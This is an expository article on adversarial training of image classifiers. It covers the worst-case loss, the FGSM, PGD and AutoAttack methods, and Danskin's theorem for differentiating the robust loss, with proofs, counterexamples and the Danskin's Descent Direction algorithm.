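# Danskin's theorem and first-order approximations of the worst-case training loss

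## The worst-case training loss and the two problems inside it

Adversarial training fits machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's output. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, on unmodified training examples. Adversarial training lowers the largest loss that any permitted change to each example can produce. This worst-case loss contains a maximum over thousands of pixel values, which creates the two problems of finding the maximum and differentiating it with respect to the model's weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, addresses the differentiation. First-order approximations, which treat the loss as linear near each example, make the maximum easy to find but introduce some error.

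### A small change that flips the answer

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to the caption under the image reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists. The pattern shifted each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and people see no difference between the two pictures. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the added pattern a perturbation.

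Goodfellow and colleagues explained the large effect of small perturbations by the number of inputs. Take a linear model whose output is wᵀx, a weighted sum of the pixel values x. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, the small effects add up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn. For 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, that is 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and with random signs the typical movement is about 0.03. A model can therefore be robust to noise and still fail badly against a perturbation of the same size computed from its weights.

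### Clean loss and robust loss

A model with weights θ receives an input x whose correct label is y. The clean loss L(θ, x, y) is the loss on the unmodified input. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to y.

Next comes a set S of allowed perturbations δ. The robust loss, or worst-case loss, is the largest loss over that set:

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

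Training minimizes the average of φ over the data, so the problem is a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on this min-max formula, and traced its history in robust optimization back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The problem has two parts. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for a maximizer, which is any perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to lower φ.

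Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker chooses a perturbation after the weights are set, with full knowledge of them. If φ is small for some input, no perturbation in S gives a high loss there, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S, and the choice of S is a modelling decision. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), mentions small rotations and shifts of the image as alternatives to pixel changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) studies both perturbed images and prompts that jailbreak language models.

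### Measuring the size of a perturbation

For images, S is nearly always a ball, the set of all perturbations whose norm (a measure of length) is at most some budget ε. Three norms are very common.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel value move by up to ε independently of the others.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
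- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so a budget spent on one pixel is gone for the rest.

Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

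Each norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a small perturbation can raise the loss when the loss is close to linear. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by gᵀδ for some fixed vector g. The dual norm of g is the largest possible increase when δ has norm at most one, and for a ball of radius ε the largest increase is ε times the dual norm. For example, let g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. In the ℓ∞ ball, the best δ is (0.1, −0.1), which changes both coordinates by the full ε and raises the loss by 0.7, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. In the ℓ2 ball, the best δ is (0.06, −0.08), which points along g and raises the loss by 0.5, or ε times the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ1 ball, the best δ is (0, −0.1), which changes only the coordinate where g is larger in magnitude and raises the loss by 0.4, or ε times the ℓ∞ norm. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

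### The training loop

A gradient is the vector of a function's partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of fastest increase. An optimizer uses the weight gradient of the loss, ∇θL, to change the model, while an attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, to change the picture. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for derivatives in neural networks, computes either gradient with about as much computation as running the network.

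Adversarial training uses both, in a loop:

1. Sample a batch of inputs x with their labels y.
2. For each input, hold θ fixed and run an attack to find a perturbation δ* in S with a high loss.
3. Compute the weight gradient at the attacked inputs, ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y), and average it over the batch.
4. Update the weights by a small step against that average, θ ← θ − η∇θL, where η is the step size, and start again.

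Adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in that it uses the attacked batch instead of the original. Many practitioners also include some loss on the original batch to protect accuracy on unmodified inputs. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* runs the loop on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. After ten passes through the data, an ordinarily trained network misclassified about 71% of attacked test digits, compared with about 2.8% for the adversarially trained one.

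The loop works, at least on easy data, but it leaves two questions open. The first is whether the gradient at the attacked input is still the right one for lowering φ. Step 3 differentiates the loss as if δ* were fixed, but the search that produced δ* depended on the weights, so changing θ slightly also changes the worst perturbation. The second is how good the attack in step 2 has to be before the update in step 4 reliably helps, since the attack returns a harmful perturbation but rarely the worst one.

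### One-step and many-step attacks

The simplest attack starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the loss near x by its value and slope there:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)ᵀδ

Only the last term depends on δ, and maximizing it over a ball is exactly the dual-norm problem. For the ℓ∞ ball the solution is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and used on the panda. It computes one input gradient and moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. For an ℓ2 ball, the analogous step is ε times the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm.

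For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true maximizer. With labels y = ±1, the clean loss is log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))), where b is a constant offset. The loss increases with the exponent, and the worst perturbation raises the exponent by ε‖w‖₁, so the robust loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))). This formula gives the worst-case loss without a search. Under the attack at ε = 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

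Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM is only as good as its first-order approximation of the loss. The next term in the Taylor expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. H measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. Where curvature is strong, the gradient at x poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the ball, and one long step can reach a loss well below the maximum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and that its perturbations are not optimal.

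Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which replaces a point outside S with the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. The method raises the loss, but it is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss. Implementations also keep pixel values in the valid range and often start from a random point in the ball. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

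Seven attack steps need seven forward and backward passes through the network before the pass that updates the weights, so each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. For logistic regression, algebra gives a formula for the worst-case loss, so no attack is needed. For deep networks, the maximum loss over the ball is, to first order, the clean loss plus ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. One could train on that sum, which adds a gradient penalty to the clean loss, without running an attack. Whether the formula can replace the attack depends on how much the neglected curvature matters.

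### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. Mądry and colleagues' results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 show why the attack must be specified. All figures are accuracies at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
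| Clean inputs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| PGD-attacked inputs | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Tested with FGSM alone, the first network appears to withstand attack on a third of the images, but an attack with twenty small steps reduces that share to almost nothing. Adversarial training helps a great deal, though it lowers clean accuracy by about eight points, and accuracy in the second row also falls under stronger attacks. Any attack can miss a damaging perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. A lower bound requires a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verification program proves that no perturbation in the ball changes the classification. Accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy.

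PGD can also fail undetected, because a failed attack looks just like a robust model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced such failures to the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but it raises the classifier's confidence to nearly 100% and makes the input gradient round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, the gradient had vanished in almost every coordinate, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

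Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

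AutoAttack has since become the usual test. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it and also invites attacks tailored to a particular defense when AutoAttack may overestimate that defense's robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports FGSM and PGD results alongside AutoAttack, which it describes as widely considered the most reliable. Bunzel (2026) collected the leaderboard's entries up to 2024 in *VanillaBench*. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track averaged 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on clean images. The most robust of the 98 scored 93.6% clean and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attacks made it misclassify about one in five of the images it got right without them.

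## Computing the gradient of the worst-case loss

Adversarial training differentiates the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed, even though that perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that the result is still the exact gradient of the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth in the weights and only one perturbation maximizes it.

### The theorem and its conditions

Fix one training example and write g(θ, δ) for L(θ, x + δ, y), so that φ(θ) is the maximum of g(θ, δ) over δ in S. Let S*(θ) be the set of maximizers at θ. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at EPFL in Lausanne, states the theorem under these conditions:

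- S is compact. For perturbations of finitely many pixel values, this means closed and bounded.
- g is continuous, and differentiable in θ for every δ in S.
- The gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) is jointly continuous, meaning that it changes continuously when θ and δ move together.

Then φ has a directional derivative along every direction h, and its value is

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h·∇θg(θ, δ)

The directional derivative is the limit of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)]/t as t approaches zero from above. Only perturbations that maximize the loss at the current weights enter the formula. A perturbation with a slightly lower loss has no effect, because its loss stays below the maximum when the step is small enough.

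If there is a single maximizer δ*, the formula reduces to h·∇θg(θ, δ*), which is linear in h. In that case φ is differentiable at θ, and

∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*)

This is the weight gradient that the training loop computes. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Training averages φ over many examples, each with its own perturbation, so the derivative of the average is the average of the derivatives.

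An ε-ball is compact, even after clipping to the valid pixel range. The statement of Danskin's theorem in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues omits the condition that g is continuous, which does not follow from the other conditions. Adding a discontinuous function of δ alone to g would leave ∇θg unchanged, but the maximum might no longer exist. The usual losses are continuous, so the omission does not matter for them.

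Joint continuity of the gradient matters more. Let g(θ, δ) = θ²δ/(θ² + δ²) for δ between 0 and 1, with g(0, 0) = 0. This function is continuous, and differentiable in θ for each δ. For θ between −1 and 1, its largest value is φ(θ) = |θ|/2, at δ = |θ|, so φ rises at rate 1/2 in either direction from θ = 0. But at θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer with derivative 0, so the formula would give 0. The formula fails because the derivative of g in θ is 1/2 along the line δ = θ but 0 at the origin.

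### A worked example

Consider logistic regression with one weight θ = 2, one input x = 1 with label +1, and perturbations of size at most 0.25. The loss is

g(θ, δ) = log(1 + exp(−θ(1 + δ)))

For positive θ, the loss decreases as δ increases, so the only maximizer is δ = −0.25. The attacked input is 0.75, and the robust loss is log(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.2014, compared with a clean loss of 0.1269.

By the theorem, the gradient of the robust loss is the ordinary θ-derivative with δ held at −0.25:

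φ′(2) = −0.75/(1 + exp(1.5)) = −0.1368

A finite-difference check computes φ at two nearby weights, finding the worst perturbation again at each one. The values are φ(1.99) = 0.2027857 and φ(2.01) = 0.2000493. Their difference divided by 0.02 is −0.1368, which agrees with the gradient from Danskin's theorem. The gradient at the clean input is −0.1192, about 13% too small in magnitude. One step of gradient descent using the Danskin gradient, with step size 1, moves θ to 2.137 and lowers the robust loss to 0.1835.

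### Proof

*The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop* (Yu, 2012) proves the theorem in a more general setting by bounding the quotient [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)]/t from above and below.

The lower bound comes from holding a maximizer fixed. Let δ* be any maximizer at θ. At the new weights θ + th it may no longer be the worst perturbation, but the maximum is at least as large as the loss there, so φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ*). At the old weights, φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*). Subtracting and dividing by t gives

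[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)]/t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ*) − g(θ, δ*)]/t

As t shrinks to 0, the right side tends to h·∇θg(θ, δ*). This holds for every maximizer δ*, so in the limit the quotient is at least the largest of these values. This lower bound holds without assuming compactness or a continuous gradient.

For the upper bound, the perturbation has to come from the new weights instead:

1. Choose step lengths t₁, t₂, … that shrink to zero and along which the quotient approaches its largest possible limit. Let δₙ be a maximizer at θ + tₙh.
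2. Then φ(θ + tₙh) = g(θ + tₙh, δₙ), while φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₙ). The quotient is therefore at most [g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) − g(θ, δₙ)]/tₙ.
3. By the mean value theorem, this bound equals h·∇θg(θ + sₙh, δₙ) for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ.
4. Because S is compact, some subsequence of the δₙ converges to a point δ̄ in S. Joint continuity of the gradient makes the bound converge to h·∇θg(θ, δ̄) along it.
5. The limit δ̄ is a maximizer at θ. For any δ in S, g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) ≥ g(θ + tₙh, δ), and by continuity of g the inequality survives in the limit as g(θ, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ).

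So in the limit, the quotient is at most the largest value of h·∇θg over the maximizers at θ. This upper bound equals the lower bound, which proves the formula.

Yu can use approximate maximizers in step 1, provided the gap between their loss and the maximum loss shrinks faster than tₙ. Step 4 asserts that a convergent subsequence exists but gives no way to compute it. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) removes the need for this subsequence with a version of the theorem whose proof works directly with sets of approximate maximizers.

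### Why the attack needs no derivative

Suppose that the maximizer is unique and moves smoothly with the weights, so that φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*(θ)). The chain rule then gives two terms:

φ′(θ; h) = h·∇θg(θ, δ*) + ∇δg(θ, δ*)·v

Here v is the rate at which δ* moves when the weights move along h. In *The converse envelope theorem*, Sinander (2019) calls these the direct and indirect effects. Differentiating through the attack would compute the indirect effect, which is zero because δ* is optimal.

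This term is zero for different reasons depending on where the maximizer lies. In the interior of S, the input gradient ∇δg vanishes, as at any smooth maximum. On the surface of an ℓ2 ball, this gradient usually does not vanish, but it points straight outward while the maximizer moves along the surface, so their product is zero. At a corner of an ℓ∞ ball, when every coordinate of the input gradient is nonzero, the maximizer does not move when the weights change slightly. This is the case in the logistic example, where the derivative with respect to δ is −0.365 and δ* stays at −0.25.

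Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −1 and 1. The maximizer is δ = θ, so it moves with θ, and the maximum is φ(θ) = θ²/2. When θ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, φ rises from 0.125 to 0.18. Holding δ at 0.5 would give 0.175, so updating the perturbation adds 0.005. For a step one tenth as long, it adds only 0.00005. This added amount is proportional to the square of the step, so it does not affect the derivative.

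Danskin's theorem does not require δ* to vary smoothly with the model parameters, since the proof does not involve differentiating it. Implementations therefore treat the perturbation as a constant, which avoids backpropagating through a multi-step ℓ2 attack. Doing so would require storing every step and computing second derivatives of the loss. Treating the perturbation as a constant is justified as long as the attack has found an actual maximizer.

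### The envelope theorem in economics

Economists call this cancellation the envelope theorem. If the market price rises slightly, the maximum profit of a company that chooses its own output rises by about the price change times its current output. The company will also adjust its output, but near the optimum this changes profit only to second order. Sinander traces the result to work on consumers and firms by Hotelling in 1932, Roy in 1947 and Shephard in 1953, and lists Danskin's papers among its later generalizations.

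Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds wherever the maximum is differentiable, even if the set of choices has no structure. If δ* is a maximizer at θ, then g(θ′, δ*) − φ(θ′) is never positive and is zero at θ′ = θ, so it has a maximum there. If both functions are differentiable at θ, their gradients must therefore be equal at that point. This argument doesn't require compactness, which Danskin's theorem uses to establish that the directional derivatives exist.

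*Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) writes out the extension to many parameters for generative adversarial networks, in which a network that produces images trains against one that tries to tell them from real ones. The paper also notes in its proof that Danskin's conditions do not guarantee a gradient, so his theorem in general gives only directional derivatives, whereas the envelope formula assumes that the gradient exists.

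Milgrom and Segal also give an integral form, which is useful for following a whole training run. If the loss is smooth in the weights, the change in φ along a straight path between two weight vectors is the integral of h·∇θg(θ, δ) over the path, where δ is a maximizer at each point. Where several maximizers tie, any choice gives the same integral. The formula holds even if the maximizer jumps from one part of the ball to another.

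### The convex version and its subdifferential

Some losses, of which the logistic regression loss is the standard example, are convex in the weights, meaning that the line segment between any two points on their graph never falls below the graph. Convex functions can have kinks, where subgradients replace the gradient. A vector v is a subgradient of a convex function φ at θ if φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′. The subdifferential ∂φ(θ) is the set of all subgradients of φ at θ.

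Robey states the convex form of the theorem. It requires that g be convex in θ for every δ, that it be continuous in δ for all weights near the point in question, and that S be compact. Then

∂φ(θ) = conv of the union of ∂θg(θ, δ) over δ in S*(θ)

where conv, the convex hull, adds all weighted averages of the vectors in a set. The formula does not need g to be differentiable. For a convex function the difference quotient can only fall as t shrinks, and this takes over the work that the continuous gradient does in the general proof.

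Half of the result takes one line. If v is a subgradient of g(·, δ*) at θ and δ* is a maximizer there, then

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ*) ≥ g(θ, δ*) + v·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ)

so v is a subgradient of φ too. For a convex problem it is therefore enough to find any one maximizer and differentiate there, since standard subgradient methods accept any subgradient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the theorem in this way to analyse robust learning of a Gaussian model. The Gaussian loss is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the analysis first rewrites it in other parameters.

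The logistic example has such a kink at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input and every perturbation gives the same loss. The θ-derivative at perturbation δ is −(1 + δ)/2, so the subdifferential is the interval from −0.625 to −0.375. Its ends are the slopes of φ just to the left and right of zero. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the inequality that defines a subgradient can fail.

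### Where the theorem came from

Danskin published the theory in 1966 for military planning. In his problems, one side chooses first and the other responds with full knowledge of that choice. In his example, one side builds a defense installation "in concrete" long before a battle, and the attacker can study it. Adversarial training has the same order of moves, with the weights chosen first. Ordinary derivatives were not enough for such problems, so Danskin introduced "a new kind of derivative" and used it to find criteria for a long-unsolved allocation problem.

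Danskin's book *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* followed a year later. There, in *The directional derivative*, Danskin (1967) considers a function of two points, one in Euclidean space and the other in any compact topological space, which readers may think of as a closed bounded set if they prefer. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, Bertsekas (1971) proved the convex version of the theorem without assuming differentiability.

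### ReLU networks break the smoothness conditions

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, has a similar kink where two values tie for the largest. In a network with these parts, the loss is still continuous and S is still compact, but two of the theorem's other requirements fail. For some δ, the loss is not differentiable in θ, and its gradient is not jointly continuous. Networks with smooth activation functions and no max-pooling satisfy both requirements.

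Mądry and colleagues give the usual reply that the problematic points have measure zero, meaning zero volume, so training will never encounter them. This is sound for a fixed input. The loss has a gradient at almost every θ, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid the exceptions with probability one. The robust loss φ also has a gradient at almost every θ, since a maximum over a bounded set of such losses cannot change arbitrarily fast. By the envelope argument, the training loop's gradient is then correct at almost every θ for which the maximizer is not on a kink.

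That last condition is the weak point, because the maximizer is not chosen at random. *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (Pauwels, 2021) gives the example g(θ, δ) = −|θ − δ|, where θ and δ both range from −1 to 1. This function has kinks only on the line δ = θ, which has no area in the plane, but the maximizer is on that line for every θ. The true φ and its gradient are therefore zero everywhere. If we write g as z − 2·ReLU(z) with z = θ − δ, and use the common software convention that ReLU has slope 0 at z = 0, the computed gradient is 1 at every θ. Gradient descent would then keep changing θ even though θ has no effect on φ.

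Exact maximizers can lie on kinks in image classifiers too. The kinks of a ReLU network cut an ℓ∞ ball into flat-sided regions, and within each region the output scores are linear in δ. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so within a region it is convex in δ and reaches its maximum at one of the region's corners. Each corner is either a corner of the ball, with every pixel value moved by the full ε, or a point where at least one unit is exactly at its kink. PGD will seldom land exactly on a kink, but it may then have stopped short of the true maximizer. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more changes of linear region along FGSM directions than along random ones. This is a reason not to treat attacked images as random draws, though it doesn't show that they lie on kinks.

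Computer arithmetic raises a separate difficulty. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, of which there are finitely many, so the set of all weight vectors a computer can hold has measure zero. An argument that ignores measure-zero sets could therefore ignore all of them. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) resolve much of this difficulty in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. They proved that, for networks with bias parameters, automatic differentiation gives the right derivative wherever one exists and elsewhere returns a Clarke subderivative, which is an average of limits of nearby gradients. They also bounded the number of weight settings without a derivative. These results cover the network's own derivative but not the derivative of a maximum. In the example −|θ − δ|, the wrong answer of 1 is a valid Clarke subderivative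 of g.

Pauwels treats the maximum for "definable" losses, a class that includes nearly all losses in machine learning. His rule takes the generalized derivatives with respect to θ and δ together and keeps only those whose δ part is zero. At exact maximizers, this gives the true gradient of φ for all weights outside a negligible set. In the example, the joint derivatives are (s, −s) for s between −1 and 1, so the rule keeps only s = 0 and gives the correct gradient. Ordinary training code computes only the θ part and does not check that the δ part is zero. His theorem also assumes that δ can take any value, so it does not apply directly to a maximizer on the edge of an ε-ball.

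Even where the gradient exists, the measure-zero argument does not show how far from that point it remains a good guide. An optimizer takes steps of finite length, and a single step can cross many kinks. Convergence proofs often assume that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the length of the step. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, shows that no such bound can hold globally for ReLU networks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) relaxes the assumption by adding a constant to the bound to cover the jumps, and uses this to derive that adversarial training has a more rugged loss surface. The best evidence that the gradients are still usable is experimental. Mądry and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and max-pooling units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the loss on attacked training examples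 fell steadily on both datasets.

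## When several perturbations are equally bad

Danskin's theorem justifies training on a single worst perturbation when that perturbation is the only maximizer. Mądry and colleagues went further in Corollary A.2 of their paper, claiming that if δ̄ is any maximizer and the weight gradient there is not zero, then −∇θL(θ, x + δ̄, y) is a descent direction for φ. This means that the directional derivative of φ in that direction is negative, so a small enough step lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false, because when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss.

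### The error in the proof

Write p̄ for the weight gradient at the chosen maximizer δ̄. The proof puts h = p̄ into Danskin's formula:

φ′(θ; p̄) = max over δ in S*(θ) of p̄·∇θg(θ, δ) ≥ p̄·p̄ = ‖p̄‖²

The inequality holds because δ̄ is one of the maximizers, so φ rises along +p̄ at a rate of at least ‖p̄‖². The proof then ends with "Therefore it gives a descent direction." That conclusion requires φ to fall along −p̄, which is a different claim.

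For a differentiable function the two claims are equivalent, since reversing the direction reverses the sign of the derivative. Directional derivatives are one-sided, however, and at the bottom of a V the function rises both ways. The correct calculation puts h = −p̄ into the formula:

φ′(θ; −p̄) = −min over δ in S*(θ) of p̄·∇θg(θ, δ)

The direction −p̄ is a descent direction for the worst-case loss exactly when p̄ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximizer. A small step along −p̄ always lowers the loss at δ̄, but it may raise the loss at another perturbation that was equally bad.

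Some ties meet this condition. In the one-weight logistic model of the previous section, all perturbations tie at θ = 0, and their gradients range from −0.625 to −0.375. These gradients are all negative, so increasing θ lowers the robust loss whichever perturbation the attack returns.

Other ties don't produce a kink. If preprocessing crops away the border of a photograph, changing the border pixels affects neither the loss nor the weight gradient, so infinitely many maximizers share the same gradient. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) states a version of Danskin's theorem, without convexity, in which the optimum is differentiable whenever all tied optimizers give the same gradient. The paper applies it to optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another at the least cost and where many optimal plans can share one gradient. For convex functions, *Witnessing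 Magic (and other Quantum Resources)* (2026) gives the condition in both directions, so the optimum is not differentiable if tied optimizers give different gradients. The envelope argument extends this two-way condition to losses that are not convex.

### Two counterexamples

Cevher's lecture course uses the simplest possible case:

φ(x) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of xδ = |x|

At x = 0 every δ gives the value 0, so every δ is a maximizer. The attack might return δ = 1, where the derivative in x is 1. By the corollary, moving x in the negative direction should lower φ. But φ(−t) = t for every positive t, so φ rises instead.

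This example refutes the corollary, though it is a little unfair to adversarial training. The point x = 0 is already the minimum of |x|, so no direction could have lowered φ. A second example, with two weights and two perturbations, removes that excuse. Let the losses at the two perturbations be

g₁ = θ₁ + 2θ₂ and g₂ = θ₁ − θ₂

up to a shared constant that keeps them positive near the origin. At the origin they tie, and their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1). The inner product of these gradients is −1, so each fails the angle condition. The table gives the rates of change along three directions.

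| Direction | Rate for g₁ | Rate for g₂ | Rate for φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∇g₁ = (−1, −2) | −5 | +1 | +1 |
| −∇g₂ = (−1, 1) | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Even if a training loop finds either perturbation exactly and computes the exact gradient of the loss there, its next step will raise the worst-case loss. A smaller step size doesn't help, because both losses are linear and a step of t times the vector raises φ by t, however small t is. There is still a direction that lowers both losses.

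Papers on adversarial training have also stated the gradient formula without its uniqueness condition. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at the optimum, with the sole caveat that an attack does not solve the inner problem exactly. In both examples above, the attack is exact but the formula still fails because φ has no gradient at the tie. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) does include the condition, in a reinforcement learning setting where a policy trains against the worst plausible behaviour of its environment. When there are several optimizers, it gives only a directional derivative, which need not be linear in the direction. It gives a gradient formula only when the optimizers are unique.

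### The shortest vector in the convex hull

The direction (−1, 0) in the table comes from a general rule. Let C be the convex hull of the gradients at all the maximizers, and let p* be the shortest vector in C. If p* is not zero, then −p* is a descent direction, and no other direction of the same length lowers φ faster.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any p in C. The segment from p* to p lies in C, so moving from p* a little way towards p cannot produce a shorter vector. This forces p*·(p − p*) ≥ 0, or p·p* ≥ ‖p*‖².
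2. Every tied gradient therefore has an inner product of at least ‖p*‖² with p*. By Danskin's formula, φ′(θ; −p*) = −‖p*‖².
3. For any direction h of length one, φ′(θ; h) is at least h·p*, since a maximum over the tied gradients is at least as large as any weighted average of them. And h·p* is never below −‖p*‖, which is the rate along −p*/‖p*‖.

If p* is zero, the same bound gives φ′(θ; h) ≥ 0 for every h, so no descent direction exists. This happens for |x| at zero, where the hull is the interval from −1 to 1. In the second example, the hull is the segment between (1, 2) and (1, −1). Its shortest vector is (1, 0), which is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second.

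Ties cause no such trouble when the inner problem is a minimization. The directional derivative is then the smallest value of h·∇θg over the tied minimizers. If p̄ is the gradient at any one of them and h = −p̄, this derivative is at most −‖p̄‖², so −p̄ is a descent direction unless it is zero. Lowering one of the tied values is enough to lower their minimum, but their maximum falls only if all of them do. In the example, stepping along −∇g₁ lowers min(g₁, g₂) at rate 5 and raises max(g₁, g₂) at rate 1. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses this argument for an attacker who alters both the input and the model, choosing each to make the attacker's own loss low.

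The inequality and the formula used in Mądry and colleagues' proof are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. It would be right if the inner problem were a minimization rather than a maximization.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest-vector rule into a training algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi. An image can have infinitely many maximizers, so the algorithm works with a finite sample of M of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the steps, here for one batch of images:

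1. Run PGD M times on every image, each time from a different starting point. This gives M attacked versions of the batch.
2. For each version, compute the weight gradient of the loss averaged over the batch. Call these vectors G₁, …, G_M.
3. Find weights α₁, …, α_M, none negative and adding up to one, that minimize the length of α₁G₁ + … + α_M G_M.
4. Divide the resulting vector by its length and step against it.

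Step 3 takes little compute because it needs only the M² inner products between the gradients, and it has M unknowns however large the network is. For two gradients, the weight on G₁ is G₂·(G₂ − G₁)/‖G₁ − G₂‖², cut off at 0 and 1. In the example this is 3/9, the one third found above. Steps 1 and 2 take most of the compute. They multiply the compute per update by about M, on top of the roughly eightfold increase from seven-step PGD.

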